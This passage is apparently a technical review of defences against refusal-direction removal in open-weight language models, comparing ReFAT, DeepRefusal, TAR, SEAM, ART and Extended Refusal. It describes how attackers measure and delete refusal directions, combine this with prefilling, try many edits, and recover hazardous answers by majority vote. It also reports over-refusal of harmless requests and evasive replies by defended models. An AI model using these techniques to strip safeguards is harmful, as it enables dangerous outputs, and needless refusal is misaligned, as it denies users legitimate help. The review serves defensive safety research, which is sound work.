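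The removal probability $p$ has a sharp threshold. On Llama-3-8B, attacks that removed the direction still succeeded 73.5% of the time after training with $p = 0.3$, but only 3.3% of the time with $p = 0.5$. It helps explain this jump that training deletes the direction only where both random choices come up. At $p = 0.3$ that is only 9% of places, which probably leaves the model enough of its old signal to keep relying on it. Higher values gave complete protection, though refusals of harmless but tricky requests also rose, from 20% with no deletion to 28.5% at $p = 0.5$ and 49.5% at $p = 1$.

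Whether over-refusal at 0.5 is acceptable depends on the evaluation. Xie and colleagues report over-refusal rates between 8.5% and 30.5% on the four models. These rates are lower than with plain refusal training on every model except Gemma, but there are no figures for the undefended models. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) tests DeepRefusal on five models with 50 harmless requests that sound dangerous. The undefended models answered 72 to 100% of them, and the DeepRefusal versions answered 34 to 72%. Compliance with ordinary requests stayed at 90% or more.

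Scores for knowledge and mathematics fell only slightly. Llama-3-8B went from 63.8 to 63.6 on MMLU and from 75.4 to 72.4 on a school mathematics test. Its score for conversation quality fell further, from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10, and the other three models lost between 0.4 and 0.9 points. Plain refusal training on the same data caused similar losses, so most of the decline probably came from the training examples rather than from deleting the refusal signal.

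### A fixed direction or a moving one

Xie and colleagues first tried to update the direction during training, as ReFAT does, but the updated direction was very unstable and often failed their two tests. On Llama-3-8B, attack success after removal was 75.8% with an updated direction, 77.4% with a separate fixed direction for each layer, and 0.2% with a single fixed direction.

ReFAT uses a moving direction and a separate one for each layer, and Yu and colleagues report 10.4% on the same model, which is hard to reconcile with Xie and colleagues' results. The moving version that Xie and colleagues trained also lost its protection against prefilling, with 76.2% attack success, although the version with a separate direction for each layer kept it. This suggests that the moving version's training run had a more general problem, so it may not have been a fair test of moving directions. But Coalson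 and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparison because it had no official code and they couldn't reliably reproduce its results. There is therefore more reason for caution about the original ReFAT numbers than about those for DeepRefusal, which has public code and which other researchers have tested.

A moving direction follows the model as it changes, but an average over 64 requests is noisy, and the direction may no longer be the one that controls refusals. A fixed direction certainly controlled refusals in the original model, but the attacker will measure the direction in the finished model, where refusal may work differently.

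### Does the protection depend on the direction used in training?

Brugere and colleagues, who propose a rival defence, argue that the robustness of models trained with ReFAT or DeepRefusal is "tied to the estimate it was trained against". Both methods leave activations for harmful and harmless prompts far apart, so an attacker can measure a new direction using other prompts, another layer or another token position. In Brugere and colleagues' own tests, five of eight models had a lower overall score with ReFAT than with no defence. Coalson and Hong similarly argue that both methods harden the existing refusal mechanism when they should add independent ones.

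In the two-number example, the averages (5, 5) and (2, 1) differ along the refusal direction (0.6, 0.8) but not along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6). Suppose that training teaches the model to mark harmful requests by moving them 3 units along the perpendicular direction, which shifts their average from (5, 5) to (7.4, 3.2). Deleting the old direction now leaves a gap of 3 between the averages, which the model can use to refuse. But if the attacker measures the new difference, (5.4, 2.2), and deletes that direction instead, the gap disappears, because deleting a difference in means always makes the two averages equal, wherever training has put the signal. Neither training loss penalises the model for using such a replacement.

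*Latent Adversarial Training (LAT) Improves the Representation* raises the related worry that hardening a model with LAT could make its refusal signal easier for an attacker to find and remove. In the paper's experiments, the training gave the model a better encoding of refusal.

The defenders have some reasons to expect better. Yu and colleagues point out that very different jailbreaks suppress the same direction, so training without that direction prepares the model for unseen attacks. Their results on jailbreak prompts support this. However, someone who writes prompts has to work with the refusal mechanism as it is, while someone who holds the weights can measure it again, so resistance to jailbreak prompts is little evidence of resistance to attacks on the weights. ReFAT's repeated measurement during training is more relevant. If the refusal signal moves to a new direction, the next measurement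 should find it there, and ReFAT will delete it, so the model has to rely on a signal that a difference in means doesn't capture. For example, if burglary requests moved activations one way and malware requests moved them the opposite way, the two shifts would cancel in the average, but later layers could still detect both.

Xie and colleagues rely on the randomness of their deletions, which should keep the model from depending on any one layer or token position. They also tested the objection by removing either the original model's direction or one measured on the defended model. Attack success was 0.4% with the original direction and 0.2% with the new one on Llama-3-8B, 1.3% and 0% on Gemma, and 0% and 36.9% on Llama-2-7B. The objection therefore held for one of the three models on which they tried both. They also removed directions built in three other ways from the defended Llama-3-8B,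 and attack success never exceeded 1.3%, though they don't say whether they built these directions on the original model or the defended one.

Coalson and Hong's independent test is tougher. Besides the difference in means, they removed a direction found with the optimisation method of Wollschläger and colleagues. These are the attack success rates:

| Model | Undefended, difference in means | Undefended, optimised | DeepRefusal, difference in means | DeepRefusal, optimised |
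|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 66.5% | 63.5% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 92.0% | 93.0% | 16.0% | 37.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91.0% | 93.0% | 0.0% | 22.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.0% | 44.0% | 9.0% | 6.5% |

DeepRefusal made every model much more robust, which counts against the strongest version of the objection. But on Llama-3-8B and Gemma 2 2B, attacks using the optimised direction did much more damage than attacks using the difference in means. Some of the apparent robustness on those models therefore came from the difference in means missing a direction that still affected refusal. Llama-2 was also the weaker of the two Llama models in Xie and colleagues' test but the stronger one here, so a single trained copy of each model isn't enough to judge the method.

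An attacker can also remove several directions together. Coalson and Hong tested this while developing their own defence, which extends the same idea over ten rounds. In each round, they find a direction that controls refusals, delete it along with all the earlier ones, and train the model to refuse anyway. For comparison, they trained a second Llama-3-8B with only the newest direction deleted in each round, which is closer to ReFAT and DeepRefusal. When they then removed all ten directions, attack success rose to 97% on the comparison model but only 1% on the model trained with all of them deleted. Deleting one direction at a time had apparently let the comparison model rely on earlier ones again. A newly optimised direction still gave 17% attack success on the stronger model.

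A test that could settle the question would give the attacker the finished model and many ways to measure the refusal direction again: new prompts, other languages, other layers, optimised directions and several directions at once. The test should be repeated over several training runs and use the highest attack success rate, counting only coherent answers. It should include the old direction as a control, because a new estimate can be worse than the old one. One rival defence in Xie and colleagues' study allowed 1.2% attack success on Llama-3-8B with a newly measured direction and 48% with the original model's. If the highest rate stayed close to the rate without any attack, the model would have learned to refuse independently of the training estimate. If the best attack worked about as well as on an undefended model while the old direction still failed, Brugere and colleagues would be right.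 Yu and colleagues report only one removal result for each ReFAT model and don't compare old and new directions, so their experiments can't settle the question for ReFAT.

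## Training against edited weights: ART

Researchers have also built defences against attackers who fine-tune an open-weight model on harmful answers. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2026) found that two of these defences, TAR and SEAM, do not reliably resist refusal removal. They proposed abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which makes the attacker's edit to the weights during training and teaches the model to withstand it.

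### What TAR and SEAM guard against

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). TAR repeatedly simulates a short harmful fine-tuning run and adjusts the original weights so that the model still favours refusals afterwards. The simulated attacks only use fine-tuning, so the training doesn't prepare the model for the deletion of a direction. Even against fine-tuning, TAR improved refusals only modestly. Average attack success on Llama-3-8B across five fine-tuning attacks was 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model, and the score for conversation quality fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

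SEAM, which Wang, Zhu and Wang presented in *Self-Destructive Language Models* (2025), makes harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Write $\mathbf{g}_a$ for the gradient of the loss on harmful answers, meaning the direction in which a small change to the weights raises that loss fastest, and $\mathbf{g}_b$ for the gradient on ordinary answers. A harmful fine-tuning step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta\,\mathbf{g}_a$, which changes the loss on ordinary answers by about

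$$\Delta L_{\text{ordinary}} \approx -\eta\,\mathbf{g}_a\cdot\mathbf{g}_b$$

SEAM trains the model so that the gradients of the attacker's loss and the ordinary loss point in opposite directions. Fine-tuning that lowers the attacker's loss then raises the ordinary loss. In the original tests, aggressive harmful fine-tuning reduced the average score of a SEAM-trained Llama-2-7B on four general benchmarks from about 51% to below 30%.

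Refusal removal changes the weights by an amount $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ computed from average activations, rather than following the harmful gradient. The ordinary loss changes by about $\mathbf{g}_b\cdot\boldsymbol{\Delta}$. SEAM's training doesn't constrain that product, so an attacker can delete the refusal direction without triggering the damage.

### Refusal removal on TAR and SEAM

Kuo and colleagues trained their own TAR and SEAM versions of Llama-3.1-8B, with shorter simulated attacks for TAR than the original authors had used. These were the attack success rates before and after refusal removal on three sets of harmful requests:

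| Requests | Undefended | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM gave almost no protection on two of the three sets. TAR did better, although it answered 29% of the HarmBench requests without any attack, four times as many as the undefended model. It also scored only 47.4% on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, compared with 68.0% for the undefended model, so some of its resistance may be due to lost ability. Prefilling with one fixed opening raised attack success by at most 9 points on any of these models.

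The paper's figures for TAR are inconsistent. For the same attack on the same model, the main results list success rates of 62% on AdvBench and 33% on HarmBench, but an appendix table lists 68% and 77%. The SEAM figures for this model size are identical in both tables, and Kuo and colleagues do not explain the difference for TAR. If 77% is right, most of TAR's advantage on HarmBench disappears.

Another comparison in the paper used a different automated judge and BeaverTails requests kept out of training. In that comparison, refusal removal succeeded on 83% of requests to the TAR model, up from 26% in the main results. The rate for the undefended model also rose, from 85% to 99%, and the gap between the two models shrank from 59 points to 16. TAR seems to help against refusal removal, but these results leave the size of the benefit very uncertain.

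### Counting the best of 96 attempts

The success rates after refusal removal in the main results are high partly because of how Kuo and colleagues counted them. For each request, they edited each of the model's 32 layers separately, at three strengths, and recorded a success if any of the 96 edited models gave a harmful answer. Against SEAM, a single edit chosen at random succeeded on 4% of AdvBench requests. Trying five random edits succeeded on 16%, twenty on 49%, and all 96 on 96%.

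If each attempt succeeded independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With $p = 0.04$, this gives 18% for five attempts, 56% for twenty and 98% for 96, which is close to the measured rates. For TAR on BeaverTails, a random edit succeeded 5% of the time, which would imply 99% after 96 independent attempts, but the measured rate was 26%. The successes must have been concentrated on the same requests, while most requests got no harmful answer from any edited model.

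This count suits an attacker who can easily make 96 altered copies and can recognise a useful answer among their outputs. It is a poor guide to the altered models that people upload to hosting sites, because each of those must use the same edit for every request. Someone who tested the edits first and picked the best one would presumably succeed much more often than the 4% for a random choice, but no more often than the combined rate.

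Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make mistakes. If it wrongly marks 1% of safe answers as harmful and its errors are independent, 62% of requests would have at least one false success after 96 attempts. Real errors are probably less independent, but measuring a success rate over many attempts still requires a very accurate judge.

### How ART trains

ART works with a set of harmful answers and a set of safe responses. Each training step has four parts:

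1. Measure the refusal direction at every layer of the current model, as a difference in means.
2. Edit one layer at a time, as an attacker would, and keep the edit that makes the harmful answers most likely.
3. Compute a loss on the edited model that falls as those harmful answers become less likely.
4. Use the gradient of that loss to update the original weights, along with ordinary training on the safe responses, and throw the edit away.

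Write $\theta$ for the original weights, $\theta'_\ell$ for the weights after an edit to layer $\ell$, and $\text{CE}$ for the model's loss on the harmful answers, which is low when the model is likely to write them. The layer that ART selects is

$$\ell^* = \arg\max_\ell\,\big[\text{CE}(\theta) - \text{CE}(\theta'_\ell)\big]$$

and the loss on the edited model, with a tiny constant $\varepsilon$ for numerical safety, is

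$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ART}} = -\log\big(\text{CE}(\theta'_{\ell^*}) + \varepsilon\big)$$

Suppose the harmful answers have a loss of 3.0 in the intact model, and that editing layers 8, 12 and 20 lowers it to 2.7, 1.5 and 2.4. ART selects layer 12, which gives the lowest loss, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ART}}$ is −log 1.5 ≈ −0.41. If training raises the edited model's loss on harmful answers back to 3.0, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ART}}$ falls to −1.10. Because of the logarithm, the gradient with respect to the loss is half as large at 3.0 as at 1.5, and it keeps shrinking as the loss rises, which limits the damage from driving the loss higher.

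The update to the original weights uses a shortcut:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta'}\mathcal{L}_{\text{ART}} + 2\,\nabla_{\theta}\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}\big)$$

The first gradient describes how the *edited* weights should change, and ART uses a shortcut by applying that change to the original weights. An exact calculation would trace the effect back through the edit. If the edit fully deletes the direction, changes to the layer's output along it have no effect on the edited model, so the exact gradient would exclude them. The shortcut includes them, which may waste part of each update. Kuo and colleagues deliberately kept the training light. For the smaller of their two test models, it ran for 200 steps of four examples each, with a new choice of layer every ten steps.

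### Editing weights or deleting activations

ReFAT and DeepRefusal delete the refusal direction from activations instead of editing weights. A full edit to the weights has the same effect, so two other differences from ART probably matter more.

ART's training attack edits a single layer, so a model could learn to withstand it by writing the refusal signal again in later layers. An attacker who edited every layer would defeat this defence. Kuo and colleagues' tests also edit one layer at a time, so their results don't show how well ART works against an attack on every layer.

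ART's loss on the edited model also makes harmful answers less likely without specifying what the model should write instead, whereas ReFAT and DeepRefusal train the edited model to refuse. TAR and SEAM use refusal data, but Kuo and colleagues left it out because they found that it increased refusals of harmless requests.

*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) provides good evidence that simulating the edit during training can change what a model learns. Russinovich trained Qwen3-14B to write a harmless marker phrase in response to certain prompts. When he trained it with the refusal direction removed, the model wrote the phrase in 0.55% of responses in its normal state and 99.98% after a fresh attack. When he trained the unmodified model instead, the rates were 78.31% and 0.14%. Both versions had the same constraints on their normal behaviour. Behaviour learned only in the intact model can evidently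 vanish after the edit, so a developer who wants refusals to survive has good reason to train on the edited model.

### ART's results and costs

Kuo and colleagues tested ART most fully on Gemma 3 1B with BeaverTails requests. Each cell gives attack success without ART and then with it:

| Starting model | No attack | Prefilling | Refusal removal | Removal and prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 6% → 0% | 20% → 5% | 93% → 49% | 96% → 67% |
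| SEAM | 7% → 0% | 16% → 2% | 80% → 64% | 76% → 68% |
| TAR | 5% → 0% | 4% → 1% | 76% → 55% | 66% → 56% |

ART nearly stopped attacks that used only prefilling, though its training doesn't simulate them. Lowering the probability of whole harmful answers probably makes the model less likely to continue one that someone else has begun. But the combined attack succeeded on more than half the requests to every model. These rates again come from the best of many edits, so they aren't directly comparable with DeepRefusal's, which come from one edit at a time.

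The paper's abstract gives ART's reduction as 10 to 20%. In percentage points, only four of the nine drops under attack fall within that range. The range is closer to the average effect of adding ART to SEAM and TAR, which was 18.5 points under refusal removal, 8.5 under prefilling and 9 under both together. The undefended model's drop under refusal removal was 44 points, more than twice the top of the range.

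On Llama-3.1-8B, with the other judge, ART reduced the success rate of refusal removal from 99% to 65% on the undefended model, from 98% to 78% when added to SEAM, and from 83% to 67% when added to TAR. Harmful fine-tuning succeeded 77% of the time on the undefended model, with or without ART. TAR alone reduced that to 50%, and TAR with ART reduced it to 43%. Adding TAR to ART therefore helped against fine-tuning but not against refusal removal.

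Kuo and colleagues measured mixed side effects on Gemma. Refusals of harmless instructions rose from 0% to 11% on the undefended model and from 3% to 9% on SEAM, but fell from 13.5% to 5% on TAR. ROUGE-L, which measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, fell from 25.8 to 24.9 on the undefended model and rose by one or two points on the others.

These measures can miss evasive answers because the researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". For example, Brugere and colleagues, who tested ART without TAR or SEAM, asked a model trained with ART how to write a controversial blog headline that would evoke strong emotions. It replied that it wasn't sure what those words meant and asked for an explanation. A search for refusal phrases would count that as a normal answer. ART's loss gives the model no better alternative to a harmful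 answer, which might encourage such replies.

### The knowledge that stays in the model

Kuo and colleagues conclude that defences which leave harmful knowledge in the model "will remain exploitable by simple jailbreaking attacks". Part of this is clearly right. Removing refusals teaches the model nothing, so its later answers draw on knowledge it already had. A defence that only makes harmful material harder to learn can't stop the model from revealing what it has already learned.

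The failures of TAR, SEAM and ART don't prove the general claim, because DeepRefusal's results show that a model can keep its knowledge and still refuse after an edit. DeepRefusal's weaker results against optimised directions are a reason to treat the remaining knowledge as a lasting risk, but whether a simple attack can reach it depends on the defence.

Removing the knowledge is difficult as well. Tamirisa and colleagues built a second version of TAR for this purpose, which Kuo and colleagues did not test. On multiple-choice questions related to biological weapons, where guessing scores 25%, it reduced Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 70.5% to 28.1%. After a range of fine-tuning attacks, accuracy averaged 35.2%. An earlier method, RMU, reduced accuracy to 31.2%, but it recovered to 64.9% after the attacks, so RMU had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. TAR's effect was more durable,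 but it also reduced accuracy on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%. Many harmful requests, such as one for a fraudulent email, don't depend on a separate body of knowledge that could be removed, because the model needs only the writing skills that make it useful.

*Fool's Gold* instead leaves the hazardous knowledge in place but makes it unreliable. Russinovich simulates refusal removal during training and teaches the model to respond with fluent answers that contain a critical error. Other losses keep its normal behaviour largely unchanged. Seven of the eight models he tested met his criteria. After refusal removal, 51 to 90% of their answers to hazardous chemical and biological requests contained a flaw that an automated judge rated as fatal. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in undefended models after the same attack.

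An attacker can still recover some of the correct material by asking repeatedly. Combining 64 answers to each request by majority vote produced a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of test prompts on Qwen3-14B, and considerably more on some other models. When the attacker could check each candidate answer, the rate for Qwen3-14B rose to 41.7%. Russinovich warns that safe deployment would require closer supervision of the false answers, since wrong instructions about a dangerous substance may still be harmful.

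## Longer and more varied refusals

ReFAT, DeepRefusal and ART all delete the refusal direction during training. A simpler proposal is to keep the training procedure unchanged and rewrite the refusals in the training data. Chat models tend to refuse in a few stock phrases. If every refusal starts with nearly the same words, training can produce them all by shifting the activations for every harmful request in the same direction. The difference in means then captures most of that shift, so deleting that direction removes most of it. Refusals that vary from request to request should require more varied shifts, which would be harder to delete together.

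Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, tested this hypothesis with longer refusals. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied the first word of the refusal. Together, the two papers give fairly good evidence that the wording of refusals affects how easily an attacker can remove them, and weaker evidence that this is because the wording spreads the refusal signal.

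### The three-part refusal

Abu Shairah and colleagues call their method Extended Refusal. Each refusal in the training data has three parts:

1. A neutral overview of the topic.
2. An explicit refusal.
3. A short ethical reason for refusing.

An ordinary chat model asked how to spoof email addresses for phishing starts its reply with "I cannot provide" or "I'm sorry". The extended refusal starts with an explanation of what email spoofing is, followed by a refusal to give techniques and a warning that phishing is illegal and can lead to identity theft.

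The researchers collected 4,289 harmful requests from four public datasets and had GPT-4o write the refusals. They added 5,711 ordinary instructions with helpful answers to keep the models useful. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct on all 10,000 examples.

To attack each model, the researchers measured a candidate refusal direction at every layer and prompt token position of the finished model. They removed each candidate from the weights and kept the one that reduced refusals most while leaving at least 70% of answers coherent. This is a reasonably demanding test of whether the defence withstands the removal of a single direction, because the attacker measures the model after the defence is in place and can try many directions.

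The October 2025 revision of the paper gives these results before and after removing the refusal signal. The refusal rates come from 550 harmful questions. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Model and refusal style | Refusals | Coherent answers | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, ordinary | 100% → 20.7% | 100% → 100% | 47.5 → 46.8 | 14.1 → 18.5 |
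| Llama-2-7B, extended | 100% → 92.7% | 100% → 89.1% | 46.4 → 41.8 | 16.7 → 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100% → 100% | 65.6 → 64.0 | 21.6 → 22.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, extended | 100% → 90.9% | 100% → 98.7% | 65.0 → 64.5 | 23.7 → 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ordinary | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100% → 100% | 60.9 → 59.6 | 24.1 → 24.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, extended | 100% → 96.7% | 100% → 96.2% | 59.6 → 54.4 | 26.7 → 49.5 |

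After the attack, the extended models kept more than 90% of their refusals, while the ordinary ones kept 13 to 21%. Before any attack, the training lowered scores on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, by about one point and raised perplexity by two to three points.

The attack did more damage to the extended models. Llama and the smaller Qwen each lost about five MMLU points, and the smaller Qwen's perplexity nearly doubled. Abu Shairah and colleagues suggest that refusal has become entangled with the model's general abilities, so an attacker can't remove refusal without harming those abilities. That would be useful in a defence, but there is little sign of it in the 3B model, which lost half a point on MMLU and still refused 90.9% of requests. The damage to the other two models may instead come from how the attack chooses a direction to remove. When no candidate removes refusals well, the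 search may pick one that the model also uses for other things.

The experiment also lacks a control for the extra training. The extended models were trained on 4,289 more refusals than the ordinary ones, so they differ in the amount of refusal data as well as its wording. In the studies of ReFAT and DeepRefusal, plain refusal training roughly halved attack success after removal on Gemma-7B but had little effect on Llama-3-8B. Neither effect is as large as the one in the table, so the wording probably contributed. Training a model on short refusals to the same 4,289 requests would have shown how much. The researchers didn't train models on refusals with only one or two of the three parts either, so it isn't clear which parts matter.

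They also did not measure over-refusal. After the training, all three models refused every harmful question, up from about 93% for two of them. A model can reach 100% by becoming more cautious about all questions, including harmless ones, and neither MMLU nor perplexity would show that.

### Counting refusals in long answers

Searching long answers for stock phrases, as Kuo and colleagues did, can mistake refusals for harmful answers, or the reverse. The version that Brugere and colleagues implemented looks for 23 phrases in the first 150 characters. In the email example above, "I'm sorry" appears only after more than 200 characters of overview. Such a search would count a correct extended refusal as a harmful answer and make the defence look ineffective.

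Searching the whole answer for refusal phrases causes the opposite error. *sudoLLM* (2025) describes a helpful medical answer that began "I am sorry to hear about the discomfort", which a phrase search would record as a refusal. Extended Refusal makes this problem worse because it trains the model to write apologies and ethical reasons. After the refusal signal is removed, the model might keep writing them and give the harmful instructions as well.

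Abu Shairah and colleagues had Qwen2.5-14B label each answer safe or unsafe instead of matching refusal phrases, and they checked the altered models with a second classifier, Llama Guard. Qwen2.5-14B and Llama Guard respectively labelled 92.7% and 90.4% of answers safe for Llama, 90.9% and 94.6% for the 3B Qwen, and 96.7% and 89.3% for the 1.5B Qwen. The paper puts the largest disagreement at 4 points, but the figures for the 1.5B Qwen differ by 7.4. The protection still looks large with either classifier.

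A "safe" answer is not always a refusal. An altered model could give the neutral overview and stop, or write nonsense, and a safety classifier would probably accept both. The coherence scores limit how many of the safe answers could be nonsense. If the two scores describe the same answers, at least 92.7 + 89.1 − 100 = 81.8% of the altered Llama's answers were both safe and coherent. The minimum is 89.6% for the 3B Qwen and 92.9% for the 1.5B. Some of these answers could still be evasive rather than refusals.

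A language model used as a judge can also mistake a warning for a refusal. In a check by Brugere and colleagues, the judge marked one answer as a refusal even though it gave steps for stealing a neighbour's Christmas decorations after a note about local laws. Extended refusals end with this kind of moral comment, so it would be useful to have people read a sample of the answers.

### How the first word shapes the refusal direction

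Labunets's analysis explains why repeated openings might concentrate the signal. A language model chooses its next token by comparing the last-layer activation $\mathbf{h}$ with an output vector $\mathbf{w}_k$ for every token $k$ in its vocabulary. The better the match, the more likely the token. Suppose a training example says that the answer should begin with token $r$, and the model currently gives each token a probability $p_k$. The change to the activation that reduces the loss fastest is

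$$\mathbf{h}^{+} = \mathbf{h} + \gamma\Big(\mathbf{w}_r - \sum_k p_k\,\mathbf{w}_k\Big)$$

where $\gamma$ is a small step size. The activation moves towards the output vector of the desired token and away from the average of what the model was going to say. If every refusal starts with "I", every harmful request gets a push towards the same vector. If some start with "Sorry" and others with "Unfortunately", the pushes differ.

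Training updates weights, not activations, so the formula only suggests what might happen. Labunets measured the real effect on the finished OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers and activations of 2,048 entries. For each answer, Labunets made one very small training step on the first token, recorded how the activation had moved, and then restored the weights. Steps on refusals moved the activations along the refusal direction, while steps on harmful answers or random English words moved them the opposite way. The pattern was clearest at layer 7, where removing the direction works well.

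At layer 7, the main axis of these movements had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction. The first word of the refusal therefore seems to explain a good part of the direction, but not all of it.

These tests also start from a model that already refuses, so they show what further training would do, not how the direction first arose. Labunets investigated its origin by comparing OLMo's released versions from successive training stages. The base model rarely refused, and removing its estimated direction changed little. After training on example answers, the model refused nearly every harmful request in the sample, and removal had some effect. Removal worked considerably better on versions from the later stages, which used preference training and reinforcement learning. The first-token analysis does not cover those methods, so something else may have made refusals easier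 to remove there.

### Stable rank

To measure concentration, Labunets takes the activation for each harmful request and subtracts the average activation for harmless ones. This gives one shift per request, and the average of the shifts is the usual refusal direction. Stacking them as the rows of a matrix $M$ makes it possible to calculate a stable rank:

$$\text{sr}(M) = \frac{\|M\|_F^2}{\|M\|_2^2} = \frac{\text{total squared length of the shifts}}{\text{largest squared length along any one direction}}$$

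Suppose four harmful requests each shift the activation by (2, 0). The total squared length is 4 × 4 = 16, all of it along the first axis, so the stable rank is 16/16 = 1. Deleting the average shift, (2, 0), leaves no shift for any of the requests.

If two requests instead shift the activation by (2, 0) and the other two by (0, 2), the squared lengths still total 16, but no direction accounts for more than 8 of that, so the stable rank is 2. The average shift is (1, 1). Deleting that direction leaves shifts of (1, −1) and (−1, 1), whose squared lengths add up to 8 across the four requests. The harmful average now equals the harmless one, but each harmful request still differs from it, and later layers could use that difference to refuse.

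By definition, one direction can hold at most 1/sr of the total squared length, where sr is the stable rank. Deleting any single direction therefore leaves at least half of the total when the stable rank is 2, and at least two thirds when it is 3.

The same calculation works for the opening words. If each refusal is a row with a 1 in the column for its first token and 0 elsewhere, the stable rank is the number of refusals divided by the count of the most common opening. Forty refusals that all start with "I" have a stable rank of 1, while forty split evenly among eight openings have a stable rank of 40/5 = 8. If "I" starts 20 of the 40, the stable rank is only 2, however varied the other 20 are. Adding a few unusual refusals to a large uniform dataset would therefore change the stable rank very little. In Qi and colleagues' test, the two phrases that opened 96.1% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers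 both begin with "I", so the stable rank of its refusals is at most 1/0.961, or about 1.04.

A high stable rank for the openings does not guarantee one for the activations. In OLMo, the activation shifts for sets of 60 harmful requests had stable ranks of only about 1 to 3.

### Varied openings on OLMo

Labunets first looked, without training anything, for a link between the variety of refusal openings and the effect of removal. Labunets assembled sets of 80 requests that OLMo already refused, with reference refusals that used between 1 and 16 different opening words per set. Sets with more openings had a higher stable rank in the middle and later layers, and removal reduced refusals slightly less. But the sets also contained different requests, so those with more varied refusals may have covered more varied topics, which would raise the stable rank by itself.

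In a second experiment, Labunets fine-tuned separate copies of OLMo to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different refusal openings. Labunets trained each copy until it refused at least 60% of the questions, so that refusal rates were similar before removal. Copies trained with more openings generally had a higher stable rank and lost fewer refusals after removal. Because only the refusals varied, this is better evidence for an effect of wording than the comparison in the Extended Refusal paper.

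The effect was moderate. Labunets attacked two of the copies at successive steps of training. The largest drop in the refusal rate was 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 points with 16. If these rates cover all 40 questions, the drops are 22 and 15 refusals, and another training run could easily change that difference of seven. In both copies, the drop was largest soon after the model had learned to refuse and shrank with further training. Developers would release a model at the end of training, when the number of openings might matter less.

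Labunets estimated the refusal direction from the same requests used to test the attack, which favoured the attacker. However, the attack was weak because it deleted only one direction. Labunets left attacks on several directions for later work and considers varied refusals "unlikely a complete defense" on their own.

### Whether the signal has spread

If refusals survive the removal of one direction, the signal may occupy several directions, or the attacker may have measured the wrong one. The second explanation is quite likely for a model trained with Extended Refusal. The attacker measures activations in the prompt, just before the answer begins. At that point an ordinary model is about to write "I cannot", while a model trained with Extended Refusal is about to begin an overview of the topic with something like "Email spoofing involves", which could equally well open an answer to a harmless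 question. The decision to refuse need not occur until the end of that overview.

The edit to the weights affects every token, including those after the overview. If the later refusal relied only on the measured direction, the attack would have removed it too. The refusals that survived must therefore rely at least partly on something else, possibly just one other direction at a later position. An attacker who measured the model at the end of the overview might find it. Abu Shairah and colleagues tried many positions, all in the prompt.

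Their own evidence of a spread signal is a single measurement. At the model's final layer, they computed the distance between the average activation for harmful prompts and the average for harmless ones, before and after removal:

| Model | Ordinary refusals | Extended refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 76.3 → 47.5 | 75.0 → 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100.9 → 67.0 | 79.6 → 71.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 112.0 → 83.3 | 74.6 → 61.0 |

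Removal reduced the distance less in the extended models, and the researchers conclude that these models still refuse because they can still distinguish the two kinds of prompt. The Llama results contradict this, because the model with the smaller distance after removal refused far more often. The extended Llama had a distance of 61.0 and refused 92.7% of requests, while the ordinary one had a distance of 83.3 and refused 20.7%. Fine-tuning may have changed the overall size of Llama's activations, which would make raw distances hard to compare, but in that case the distances can't support the researchers' conclusion either.

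The distance also doesn't measure how many directions the model uses, because the difference between two averages is always a single vector. And a direction that separates the prompts doesn't necessarily control refusal. On an undefended Llama-3.2-1B, Brugere and colleagues found a direction that separated harmful from harmless requests slightly better than the difference in means did. Removing it raised their harm score, which runs from 0 to 1, from 0.08 to 0.40, while removing the difference in means raised it to 0.54. The direction they found already separated the prompts at the first layer, where it probably reflected their subject matter.

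Stable rank is more relevant because it measures how much of the activation shift lies along one direction. But that shift includes everything that distinguishes the harmful requests from the harmless average, including their topics. Labunets notes that stable rank doesn't measure how strongly a direction controls refusal. The chemistry experiment used the same questions for every copy, so topics can't explain why the stable rank rose. Some of the rise could still come from the model preparing different first words, even if the mechanism that triggers refusal is much the same as before.

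Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) provide related evidence from larger models in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*. They trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse, once with plain example answers and once with answers that included reasoning about the request's safety before the decision. Like extended refusals, the answers with reasoning are longer and the decision comes later. In all three models, the two kinds of training produced different refusal directions. In Llama and Qwen, the size of the refusal direction relative to the overall size of the activations was largest around layers 22 to 30 after plain training. After training on reasoning, it grew gradually through the network without a sharp peak.

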